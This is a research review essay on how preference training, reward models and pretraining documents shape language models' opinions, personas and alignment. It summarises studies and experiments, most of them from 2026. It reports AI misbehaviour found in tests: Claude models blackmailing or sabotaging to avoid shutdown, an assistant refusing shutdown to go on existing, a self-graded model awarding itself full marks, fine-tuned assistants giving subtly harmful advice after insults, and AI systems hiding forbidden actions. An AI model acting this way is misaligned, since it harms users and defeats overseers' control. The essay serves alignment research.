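Preference training can change a model's stated opinions when the data asks for it. Bhatia and colleagues write that DPO strengthens opinions the model already leans towards but only partly shifts it towards others. This fits Qwen3-4B's answers on immigration, where support rose by 56 points when the data favoured it, while opposition rose by only 16 when the data favoured that. The Llama model's answers on abortion do not fit, because one position gained 90 points, which leaves almost no room for any other.

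The paper attributes PPO's small effects to its penalty for moving away from the instruction-tuned model, and weakening the penalty did allow more change. But in the models trained on Alpaca, PPO made opposition to progressive economic policy 54 points more likely, compared with 31 for DPO. The paper reports identical drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, so at least one set is probably a mistake. If the numbers are right for either model, PPO does not always preserve what the model learned from instruction tuning.

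The comparison between algorithms has another weakness. The researchers followed common recommendations for each method, which made the learning rate for DPO 20 times the one for PPO and SimPO. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, so DPO's larger effects may partly reflect larger steps. This doesn't affect the main finding about data, because each algorithm's settings were the same for the ordinary and synthetic pairs.

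Reinforcement learning without preference pairs can also change dispositions when the reward targets them. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for traits such as truthfulness and accepting human correction. After 100 training steps, the model showed more of these traits in subjects outside the training data and did better on broader alignment tests. It also became less likely to misbehave when assigned a harmful persona. The effects on two newer models were much weaker. The researchers suspect that these models had less room for improvement and that the synthetic training data was not good enough to improve them.

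Such experiments show that a stage can change a trait, but not how much each part of the reward contributed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

### The evil direction in OLMo 3

The persona vector results from OLMo 3 seem to show a larger role for preference training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added vectors from the base model's checkpoints to three successive versions of the assistant, taken after instruction tuning, DPO and the final reinforcement learning. They call a trait suppressed if its vector has less effect on a later version.

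After instruction tuning, only the impoliteness vectors had less effect than on the base model. The evil and sycophancy vectors lost much of their effect at the DPO stage. The final reinforcement learning stage reduced the effects only slightly further.

The researchers attribute the impoliteness result to the polite tone of the instruction-tuning examples, and the later suppression of evil to preference data that discourages harmful content. The second explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure how often the preferred and rejected answers in that data differed in harmfulness.

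The evil vectors seemed to work better after instruction tuning than before it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that vectors are easier to extract from an instruction-tuned model, but this can't explain the transfer results, where all the vectors came from the base model. The change in format may explain them better. The base model was completing sentences about a character called Alex, while the instruction-tuned model was answering questions as itself. DPO did not change the format, so the drop at that stage is easier to interpret than the rise before it.

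This is compatible with the finding that preference training barely changes a model's values, because the two studies measured different things. Bhatia and colleagues measured the opinions a model gives when asked about politics, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how far an artificial push could make it act badly. An assistant might never volunteer a cruel answer before or after DPO, yet become much harder to push into giving one. It could also become more resistant to the evil vector without changing the opinions it gives about immigration.

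The low value gap may explain how one dataset could produce both results. If two answers express the same view of immigration but one insults the reader, DPO would discourage the insult and leave the political opinion unchanged. Researchers could check this by asking the 550 political questions at each stage of OLMo 3's post-training, or by steering the models from *Value Drifts* with evil vectors before and after preference training.

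Yang, Zehr and colleagues found the strongest traces of sycophancy in instruction-tuning data, while OLMo 3 became harder to steer towards sycophancy only at DPO. These findings may conflict, but they could both be right if instruction tuning adds the habit and DPO reduces it. It's also unclear how general the OLMo result is. In the replication on Apertus-8B, the finished assistant generally showed less suppression, with evil as the main exception. The researchers tested only the base model and the finished assistant in that replication, so they can't tell which stage was responsible.

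A model that responds less to steering after DPO may still represent evil. It might use the same representation less, or DPO might have added something that counteracts it. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, preference training made choices depend more on an existing direction for valence. This suggests that preference training can change how a model uses a direction without creating or erasing it.

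### Reward models that prefer love or freedom

A reward model can bring its own values into preference training. Developers usually make one by training an existing language model to give each answer a single score, with higher scores for answers people prefer. If the original model favours certain values, the scores may favour them too.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looks for such biases in ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Google's Gemma 2. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This covers every possible single-token answer, not just those a model happens to write. A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same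 developer, trained on the same preference data, gave its highest to versions of "Freedom".

The new study used 54 variations of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It also used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency (individual goals and ability) and communion (relationships with others). For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as one would expect if the scores reflected values and not just how common the words are.

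The difference is relative, because even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. For the Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to agency and communion words as answers. Llama again ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the instruction-tuned and base versions. This is the best evidence that the difference predates post-training, although it doesn't show which pretraining documents caused it.

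They also treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. Suppose *π₁* is a model before preference training, *r* is the reward and *π₂* is the model after ideal training, with a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from *π₁*. Then

*π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β )*

An answer becomes more likely if its reward is high, but its earlier probability still counts. Solving for the reward gives

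*r(x,y) = c(x) + β log[ π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ]*

where *c(x)* is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The formula can be applied to almost any two models, even if neither was trained from the other. If *π₁* is Gemma and *π₂* is Llama, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma's answers into Llama's. The terms inside the DPO loss above have the same form, which is why DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

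In practice, the raw formula exaggerates tokens that neither model would ever use. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 50%. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.6. A meaningless token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets 6.9, although nobody would ever see it. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

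*½(p + q) · (log q − log p)*

Here *p* is the token's probability under the first model and *q* is its probability under the second. "Freedom" now scores 0.48, and the meaningless token scores almost zero. To test the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the score identified those words.

For the actual models, "Freedom" scored highest in the direction from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, at 0.50, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the difference generally increased with model size. All the pairings used the same question, so they are better evidence that the contrast is consistent across the two families than that it extends to other questions.

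### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed early, and stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing.

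They also used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference. More pairs reduced the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 or more. The gap remained large in reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a technique designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its biases.

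A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its difference from the others did not shrink during training on Skywork, and may have grown. The gap between the Qwen and Llama models remained at the largest amount of data the researchers tried. The figure of 100,000 pairs is therefore specific to Llama and Gemma, and to two groups of words.

The number of preference pairs needed to overcome the bias may also depend on the training method. The experiments used LoRA, which learns a small correction to the model's weight matrices instead of changing every weight freely. Full training might need fewer pairs. The experiments also started from instruction-tuned models, so the reward models could have inherited biases from post-training as well as pretraining.

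These results suggest another reason preference training may leave values in place. PPO penalises an assistant for moving away from its starting point, and its reward model may have inherited similar leanings from the same family of language models. The contrast within each pair of responses probably matters more than the number of pairs. DPO changed the Llama model's position on abortion almost completely with fewer than 10,000 pairs of opposing opinions, whereas 77,000 ordinary pairs left a clear difference between reward models. The two experiments measured different things, but in both, ordinary preference data seems to have contained little information about the values in question.

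### Features that post-training reuses and features it adds

A model's opinions and rewards are outputs, so measuring them can't show whether post-training built new representations. Researchers can investigate this by training a sparse autoencoder on a base model and applying it to the chat model made from that base. If the autoencoder still reconstructs the chat model's activations well, that model must represent much of its information along the same directions. Anthropic cites such successful transfers as evidence that post-training mostly reuses what pretraining learned.

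An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss something important, because most of the variation in activations comes from things like topic and grammar. If a new direction for refusing requests accounted for 1% of the variation, an SAE that missed it completely could still reconstruct the other 99%.

A crosscoder is better suited to finding additions, because it learns one dictionary for both models. Each feature has one activation value, *z*, and two directions, *d_base* and *d_chat*, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If the two directions have similar lengths, the models share the feature. If *d_base* is almost zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. The small set of new features mentioned earlier, including those for refusal and false information, came from this kind of comparison.

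The method can also exaggerate what is new. To limit the number of active features, a common version of the crosscoder adds a penalty of *λz(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)* for each one. Suppose a concept contributes 3 units to the chat model's activation and 0.15 to the base model's, and *λ* is 0.4. Minimizing the squared error plus the penalty reduces each contribution by *λ*/2, or to zero if it is smaller than that. The crosscoder therefore assigns the concept a contribution of 2.8 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The concept would look entirely new even though the base model already represented it weakly.

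Marks, Lindsey and Olah caution that inherited features may be easier to interpret, which would make the opposite error possible too. A feature that developed specifically for being an assistant might respond to a mixture of situations that people have no word for, so nobody would be able to label it.

Researchers can avoid dictionaries by subtracting one model's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did this for models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. The differences on the first few tokens of unrelated text revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. Steering with these differences made the model write text that resembled the fine-tuning data. The method may work less well for a normal assistant, because post-training on thousands of subjects would not leave one obvious theme.

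A trait can be hard to remove even when it is known to come from instruction tuning. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines three such traits in Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. It reports that filtering out the training examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. Whatever teaches the trait may therefore be spread across examples that look harmless.

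### When a model chooses its own reward

Post-training normally has a target, such as polite answers or correct code. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) removed most of that target by letting Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, grade itself. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about its own nature, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong asked it for a reward from 0 to 9, without telling it what to reward. In half of the 60 runs, Zhong also explained in this request that the model was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

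The training algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the prompts in the same order, but the resulting models all differed somewhat. One identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China and another as Llama 3. Others gave answers that were blissful, loyal to the Party or barely comprehensible. At least one learned to describe its own answer as complete and deserving full marks.

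This probably happened because small chance differences reinforced themselves. If a few answers in one run were slightly more mystical and received high scores, the next answers would have been more mystical, and the model grading them would have changed too. That would fit the idea that one set of weights can produce many characters and that training strengthens some of them. But the experiment doesn't show that all these characters came from pretraining, since reinforcement learning could have produced something new, especially where the text no longer made sense.

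Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. Claims about feelings are particularly hard to interpret. The original model always denied having feelings or being conscious, while many of the trained models said they had feelings or were conscious. However, many of them had learned to answer "Yes" to any question.

*What am I, if not an AI?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to stop two chat models from identifying themselves as language models, without specifying who they should be instead. In most runs, Mistral 7B became a Catholic American woman. Llama 3.1 8B produced a wider range of people, mostly from the rural American working class. A reward that only rules out one identity seems to leave the choice of a new one to tendencies the model already has, which can be strong enough to produce the same person repeatedly.

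## Experiments that change the training data

Comparing finished models or successive checkpoints seldom shows which part of training produced a tendency, because the data, the format and the training algorithm usually change together from one stage to the next. Researchers can get a firmer answer by training the same model twice and changing only one part of the data. Any difference between the two results that is larger than chance would produce must then come from that change, even if nobody knows how it had its effect.

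Pretraining is expensive, so most researchers vary the data only in a later stage of training, and those who start from scratch use small models. Changing only one thing is also hard, because someone who removes a tenth of the text must either train the model on less text or repeat some of what remains.

### Documents about good and bad AI

Pretraining text includes novels in which AI turns on people and research papers on how AI might deceive its developers. A model might learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave and act that way, which some researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* on four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of midtraining data.

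The first model received the text unfiltered. For the second, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. These made up 9.3% of the pretraining text, and the researchers repeated other documents to replace them. The third and fourth models received all the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI acts badly in one set and well in the other. Both sets mix news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, film summaries and some science fiction.

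The test consisted of 4,174 dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the official specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which they could use to test whether the effect extends to new situations. All four models then went through the same instruction tuning and preference training, using data from OLMo 3. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The post-trained models had a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

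| Training text | Covered questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Covered questions, post-trained | Held-out questions, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect. The effect carried over to the held-out questions and persisted after post-training, although without the system prompt the post-trained model's rate on the covered questions was somewhat higher, at 13%. To explain why adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI, Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the added documents an AI considers the bad option before rejecting it, whereas the filtered training data contained almost nothing about such decisions.

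### What the two-choice test can show

With only two options, a model that guesses will be wrong half the time. If it guesses on a fraction *g* of the questions and picks the misaligned option at rate *m* on the others, its score is

*g/2 + (1 − g)m*

A model that guessed on 90% of the questions and never deliberately chose the misaligned option would score 45%, the same as the unfiltered model. Guessing would also produce the 51% scored by the model trained on text about bad AI, so neither number by itself shows a bad disposition. The drop to 31% after filtering is harder to explain as guessing, since removing text about AI should make a model guess more.

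Scores well above 50% would be better evidence, and the researchers did get some by adding the same kinds of documents later. One pair of models received them only during midtraining. Another received them in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of which were synthetic. These are the results on the covered questions, with the same system prompt as before for the post-trained models:

| When the documents were added | Bad AI, base model | Bad AI, post-trained | Good AI, base model | Good AI, post-trained |
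|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 51% | 21% | 9% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 67% | 42% | 6% | 14% |
| Last billion tokens | 74% | 43% | 1% | 9% |

The late documents changed the base models more than the earlier ones did, though there were only about a tenth as many. The model whose training ended with documents about misaligned AI still chose the misaligned option 68% of the time on held-out questions. This is the paper's best evidence that text about misaligned AI can make a model more misaligned.

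Oddly, the model trained on documents about bad AI throughout was better behaved after post-training than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target, which resembles findings about toxic text. But this model had also become much less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while the proportion of documents about bad AI stayed the same, and they have no clear explanation for that. They could train each model only once, so the odd result may be a peculiarity of one run. Their measure of error covers different wordings of the questions, not different training runs.

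Ordinary training, without these documents added, can also produce low scores on this test. With the same system prompt, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned option 8% of the time and OLMo 3 7B 13%. Both are more capable than the models in the experiment, so adding good examples might help a better-trained model less.

The documents seem to have changed only part of the models' character. Base models trained on documents about good AI scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but the Big Five traits hardly differed between the models, and post-training removed most of the differences in the darker traits. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment when models were later trained on bad data. The models may have learned mainly how an AI behaves when it could deceive people or seize power, which was the subject of the documents.

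In one variant, the researchers rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind AI, giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and steadfast companion. Training on these stories lowered misalignment much less than training on documents written for the test's scenarios. One possible reason is that much of the novels' text is plot and scenery, but they also resemble the test less, so this comparison doesn't establish whether fiction itself is the problem.

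### Teaching Claude the reasons

Anthropic has had better results with stories. Its Claude 4 models sometimes used blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or caused it as a side effect of training for other abilities. They now think the main cause was that nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so when Claude had to act through software tools, it fell back on what pretraining text had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. In one scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

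The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant resists temptation. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They then generated new answers with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets, but it discussed its ethical reasons more in the new one. Training on the best version of the new set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

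A quite different dataset worked equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In this dataset, the user faces a dilemma, for example because breaking a rule would help them reach a reasonable goal, and Claude only gives advice. Most of the benefit came from the last step in making the data, when Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

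The advice data also improved the model's results on a broader automated audit, while training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A good test score can therefore mean that training fixed little beyond the tested scenario.

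Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI, then on a generic set of chats. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not target blackmail. About 12,000 of the stories show psychological skills, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrate the character's thoughts. Adding these reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In experiments on a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

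The stories may have worked better here than in *Alignment Pretraining* because they explain the character's decisions, or because Claude is a much larger model. The researchers do not know which part of the stories matters, and they think any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough. The baseline model skipped the document stage, so the comparison does not show whether the stories' content made the difference or whether extra training on any stories would have had the same effect. A control model trained on equally long stories about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would settle this.

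They found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. More training on good answers did not close this gap, which also appears in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn a character's values without fully adopting them. This fits the finding by Minder and colleagues that a persona from pretraining had little visible effect until post-training connected it to the assistant.

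### How easily other data overrides the lesson

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, an independent group (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this kind of training holds up. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes. One set of documents described AI dispatchers that follow a charter of seven rules, and another described dispatchers that maximise profit. They continued the pretraining of several base models on one set or the other, using up to a billion tokens. After ordinary instruction tuning, they fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments for which the charter and profit led to the same choice.

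The documents then determined how the models acted when the two motives conflicted. For the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, the version trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version trained on documents about profit chose the most profitable ship 92% of the time. So the same fine-tuning examples can teach different motives, depending on the model's earlier training.

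But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the first rate fell from 90% to 13%. With 164 examples that favoured the charter, the second rate fell from 92% to 46%. In each case, 164 fine-tuning examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents.

This result is less surprising than the 2% figure makes it look. A dispatcher who follows the charter and one who wants profit would answer every ambiguous example the same way, so those examples don't change the probabilities in the Bayesian calculation described earlier. The other 164 examples are the only evidence about motives in the fine-tuning data, and they all support the same motive. Still, real post-training data surely contains some examples that conflict with a developer's intentions, and nobody can count on finding them all.

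The models also had trouble with rules missing from the fine-tuning examples. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on five of the seven rules and tested them on the other two. Training on documents about the charter before fine-tuning raised compliance with the missing rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gain shrank further when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone follow them. These limits matter because developers hope such documents will cover situations for which they have no examples.

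Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In a Gemma 4 model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper ship anyway.

These results are less encouraging than Anthropic's, but differences between the experiments could explain why. The charter is a set of arbitrary rules in an invented world, whereas honesty and kindness are familiar from pretraining, so a model may generalise them more easily. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, which is consistent with the documents, while the dispatch task rewarded both motives equally. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not match what AI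 companies do.

A later assessment from within Anthropic is closer to their view. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The update explains the team's priorities rather than reporting an experiment, so it doesn't measure how often training fails. Its assessment is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where training on some datasets generalised much better than training on others, but it suggests that those successes have not solved the problem.

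### Stories about people

These documents all describe AI systems, but *Story Imprinting* tested whether an assistant also learns from stories that contain only humans. In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice about everyday matters such as planning a trip. In most of the stories, both people are polite and the advice is good. In some, the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

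They then tested the assistant in ordinary conversations about other subjects, with another model playing the user. When only 100 of the 6,000 stories (1.7%) contained sabotage, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on polite stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. In one conversation, a fine-tuned model gave safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then, after an insult, recommended bypassing it.

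In the second experiment, the characters never stated the trait. The helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, and the narration only hinted at how they felt about the work. For example, one helper's fingers rest on the grid like a pianist's on the keys, while another's stop as though the air had thickened. The researchers removed any story in which the narration stated a preference outright. They then fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on the remaining stories and asked it to choose between a spreadsheet task and one that involved comforting someone.

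| Stories | Chose spreadsheets over comforting | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books or films |
|---|---|---|
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The assistant had picked up a preference that nobody in the stories stated. A liking for spreadsheets also carried over to logic puzzles, which did not appear in the stories, but a dislike of spreadsheets hardly did.

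### Which characters have the most influence

To compare the influence of different characters, the researchers gave each type its own harmless quirk. In one dataset, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers also trained models with the quirks swapped, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. The gap was smaller between polite people who gave help (roughly 30%) and polite people who asked for it (roughly 20%).

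The researchers call this the affinity effect, because the assistant learns more from characters who resemble it. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed the result, so the model had learned both quirks and connected each to a type of person. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about humans did. How a character behaves may therefore matter more than whether it is an AI. If so, developers who add good examples of AI to the training data are covering only some of the relevant text.

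The effect can also reveal something about the Assistant that would be hard to guess. The researchers wrote story templates that left a university's name blank on details such as a branded cup or a diploma. They filled the blanks with either an elite university, such as MIT, or a less prestigious one, such as the University of Northern Iowa. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite characters' quirk 49.6% of the time and the other characters' quirk 21.7% of the time. Since the templates were the same, the university names must account for the difference.

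Beliefs transferred as well. In another set of stories, some characters argued for protecting future generations and others for helping people alive today. When the elite characters argued for protecting future generations, 54.8% of the model's answers to open questions favoured the future, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned the characters' universities at random. When the elite characters argued for helping people alive today, the rate fell only to 21.1%.

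The researchers suggest that the model represents the Assistant as similar to elite graduates, either because both are knowledgeable about technical subjects or because imagining such a person helped the model do well in post-training. Simple trust in people from famous universities could explain the change in the model's beliefs, but not the quirk of making odd comparisons with otters or octopuses, because such a comparison contains nothing to trust.

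### Whether this contradicts the persona selection model

According to the persona selection model, a training example matters for what it implies about the character who is answering. *Story Imprinting* raises two objections to this account. A third-person story about Marco and Mai implies nothing about the Assistant. The pretraining text is also unlikely to contain a helpful character who starts talking about bees when told not to do something, so training could not have selected one. The paper proposes instead that the model matches internal states. If its state after an insult in a chat is similar enough to its state after an insult in a story, the model continues the chat in the same way as the story.

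A defender of the theory could reply that training can change two things. Let *t* be a type of character and *b* a behaviour. Then

*P(b | Assistant) = Σ P(t | Assistant) · P(b | t)*

The sum runs over all types of character. Training on insecure code changes the first factor by making the Assistant more likely to be a malicious character. Training on the stories changes the second by teaching the model something new about what helpful people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, the model treats the Assistant as helpful with 80% probability and dismissive with 20%, and each type shows its quirk 60% of the time. The Assistant would then talk about bees 48% of the time and about crows 12%, close to the actual results. A system prompt that reversed the first two probabilities would also reverse the quirks, as happened in the experiment.

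Under this reply, the model still treats the Assistant as one character among many, which is the most important part of the theory. Otherwise there would be little reason to expect the Assistant to copy the people it resembles. But the reply is incompatible with the idea that post-training only chooses from characters that already exist, and it makes the theory harder to use. To predict the effect of a dataset, a developer would have to know which people the model treats as similar to the Assistant, and few developers would have guessed that these include graduates of Yale.

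In most of the experiments, the training data consisted of a user asking for a story and the Assistant writing it, so the training acted directly on the Assistant's own answers. The affinity effect largely reappeared when the researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on the stories as plain text, but it was much weaker when they mixed the stories with other text, as in real pretraining. The experiments show that human characters can influence an assistant, but not how much the characters in ordinary novels and web pages do.

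### Changes inside the models

These studies mostly measured choices and answers, so they do not show which internal representation changed. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* could have shifted a general representation of what is worth choosing, or they could have taught the model a fact about how AI systems act, which it uses only when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. The small differences in personality favour the second possibility. Researchers could test this by having the models answer the same dilemmas as a human character and checking whether the one trained on documents about good AI still chooses better.

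Tice and colleagues have released their models, which differ mainly in the documents about AI in their training data. Researchers could extract a value direction from each model and compare the directions. They could also test the internal-state explanation by recording the internal states of GPT-4.1's open-weight counterparts, such as Kimi-K2.6, just after an insult in a story and just after one in a chat. If the explanation is right, the assistant should sabotage most often where the two states are most alike.

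The ship experiment gives a reason to choose such measurements carefully. The two models trained on text about the charter, one with the 164 conflicting examples and one without, gave almost the same answers in conversation. Both described the rules correctly and ranked them above profit, but only one usually followed them. A probe trained on their answers about the charter might find the same value in both.

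Researchers also cannot easily use retraining to measure the effect of individual documents. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $35,000, so the researchers could compare broad kinds of text but could not test each of their nearly 15 million synthetic documents separately.

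## Tracing persona features back to documents

Researchers can connect a representation to individual documents with methods that take less compute than retraining. Influence functions estimate how the model would change if a document were added to or removed from the training data. Retrieval by activation ranks documents by how strongly they activate a feature when the trained model reads them. Both methods give estimates, and checking them still requires retraining on different data.

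### Influence functions

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Let *f* be the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer. Let *θ* be the model's weights and *L(z, θ)* its prediction error on a document *z*. Adding a copy of *z* to a training set of *N* documents changes *f* by approximately

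*Δf ≈ −(1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)*

The last term, with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. The Hessian, *H*, measures how sharply the total error rises when the weights move, so its inverse shrinks any movement that would sharply raise the error on the rest of the data. *∇f* converts the movement into a change in *f*. Removing a document reverses the sign of that change.

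Suppose a model has one weight, *θ*, and training minimizes the total error *½(θ − z)²* over the numbers *z* = 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best weight is their average, 3. *H* is 1, and a new example of 8 has a gradient of 3 − 8 = −5. The formula predicts that adding this example will raise the weight by 5/4, to 4.25. Retraining on all five numbers gives 4. The estimate is slightly off because the formula assumes a very small change in the data, which is more reasonable with millions of documents.

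Large networks cause worse problems. *H* has a row and a column for every weight, so Grosse and colleagues had to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a single best set of weights, which doesn't happen in practice. For a real model, it estimates something closer to the effect of a little extra training on the document while keeping the model near its current weights and outputs. Grosse and colleagues expect this estimate to miss major reorganisations of a model's representations during training, which seriously limits its use for studying how a persona first formed.

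In one example, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down because it wanted to go on living and learning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which the crew has to leave behind the ship's computer, Hal, which enjoys working with people. Another influential passage described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. In an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages only shared wording with the answer, such as a news article about a government that had "no right to continue existing".

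The researchers conclude that role-playing comes mainly from imitating similar behaviour in the training text rather than from sophisticated planning. This supports the persona selection model. Hal isn't the only source of the answer, though, because influence was spread over many passages, and the researchers could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. They also calculated influence for pretrained models, although the assistant that gave the answer had been fine-tuned.

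Later work found that influential documents often don't look like the behaviour they influence. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the passages that most influence a factual answer don't always state the fact, although this gap narrows in larger models. *Under the Influence* (2026) evaluated several versions of the method on pretraining data and found that the top documents were relevant on average but did not always have the property in question. A document that makes a model crueller may therefore contain no cruel character. Checking a document's influence by retraining takes a lot of compute, even for simpler subjects. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours on retraining.

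### From influence to retrieval

If *f* is the probability of one particular answer, the method may find documents that match the answer's incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned Qwen model whose advice on violent revenge also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Standard influence functions traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. When the researchers replaced *f* with the activation along a persona vector for evil, they found examples about crime, conspiracy theories and slavery.

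Their mathematics also shows how retrieval is related to influence. If *a(z)* is the model's activation on a training example and *v* is the persona vector, a series of simplifications reduces the influence on *v* to

*v · [a(z) − a(z′)]*

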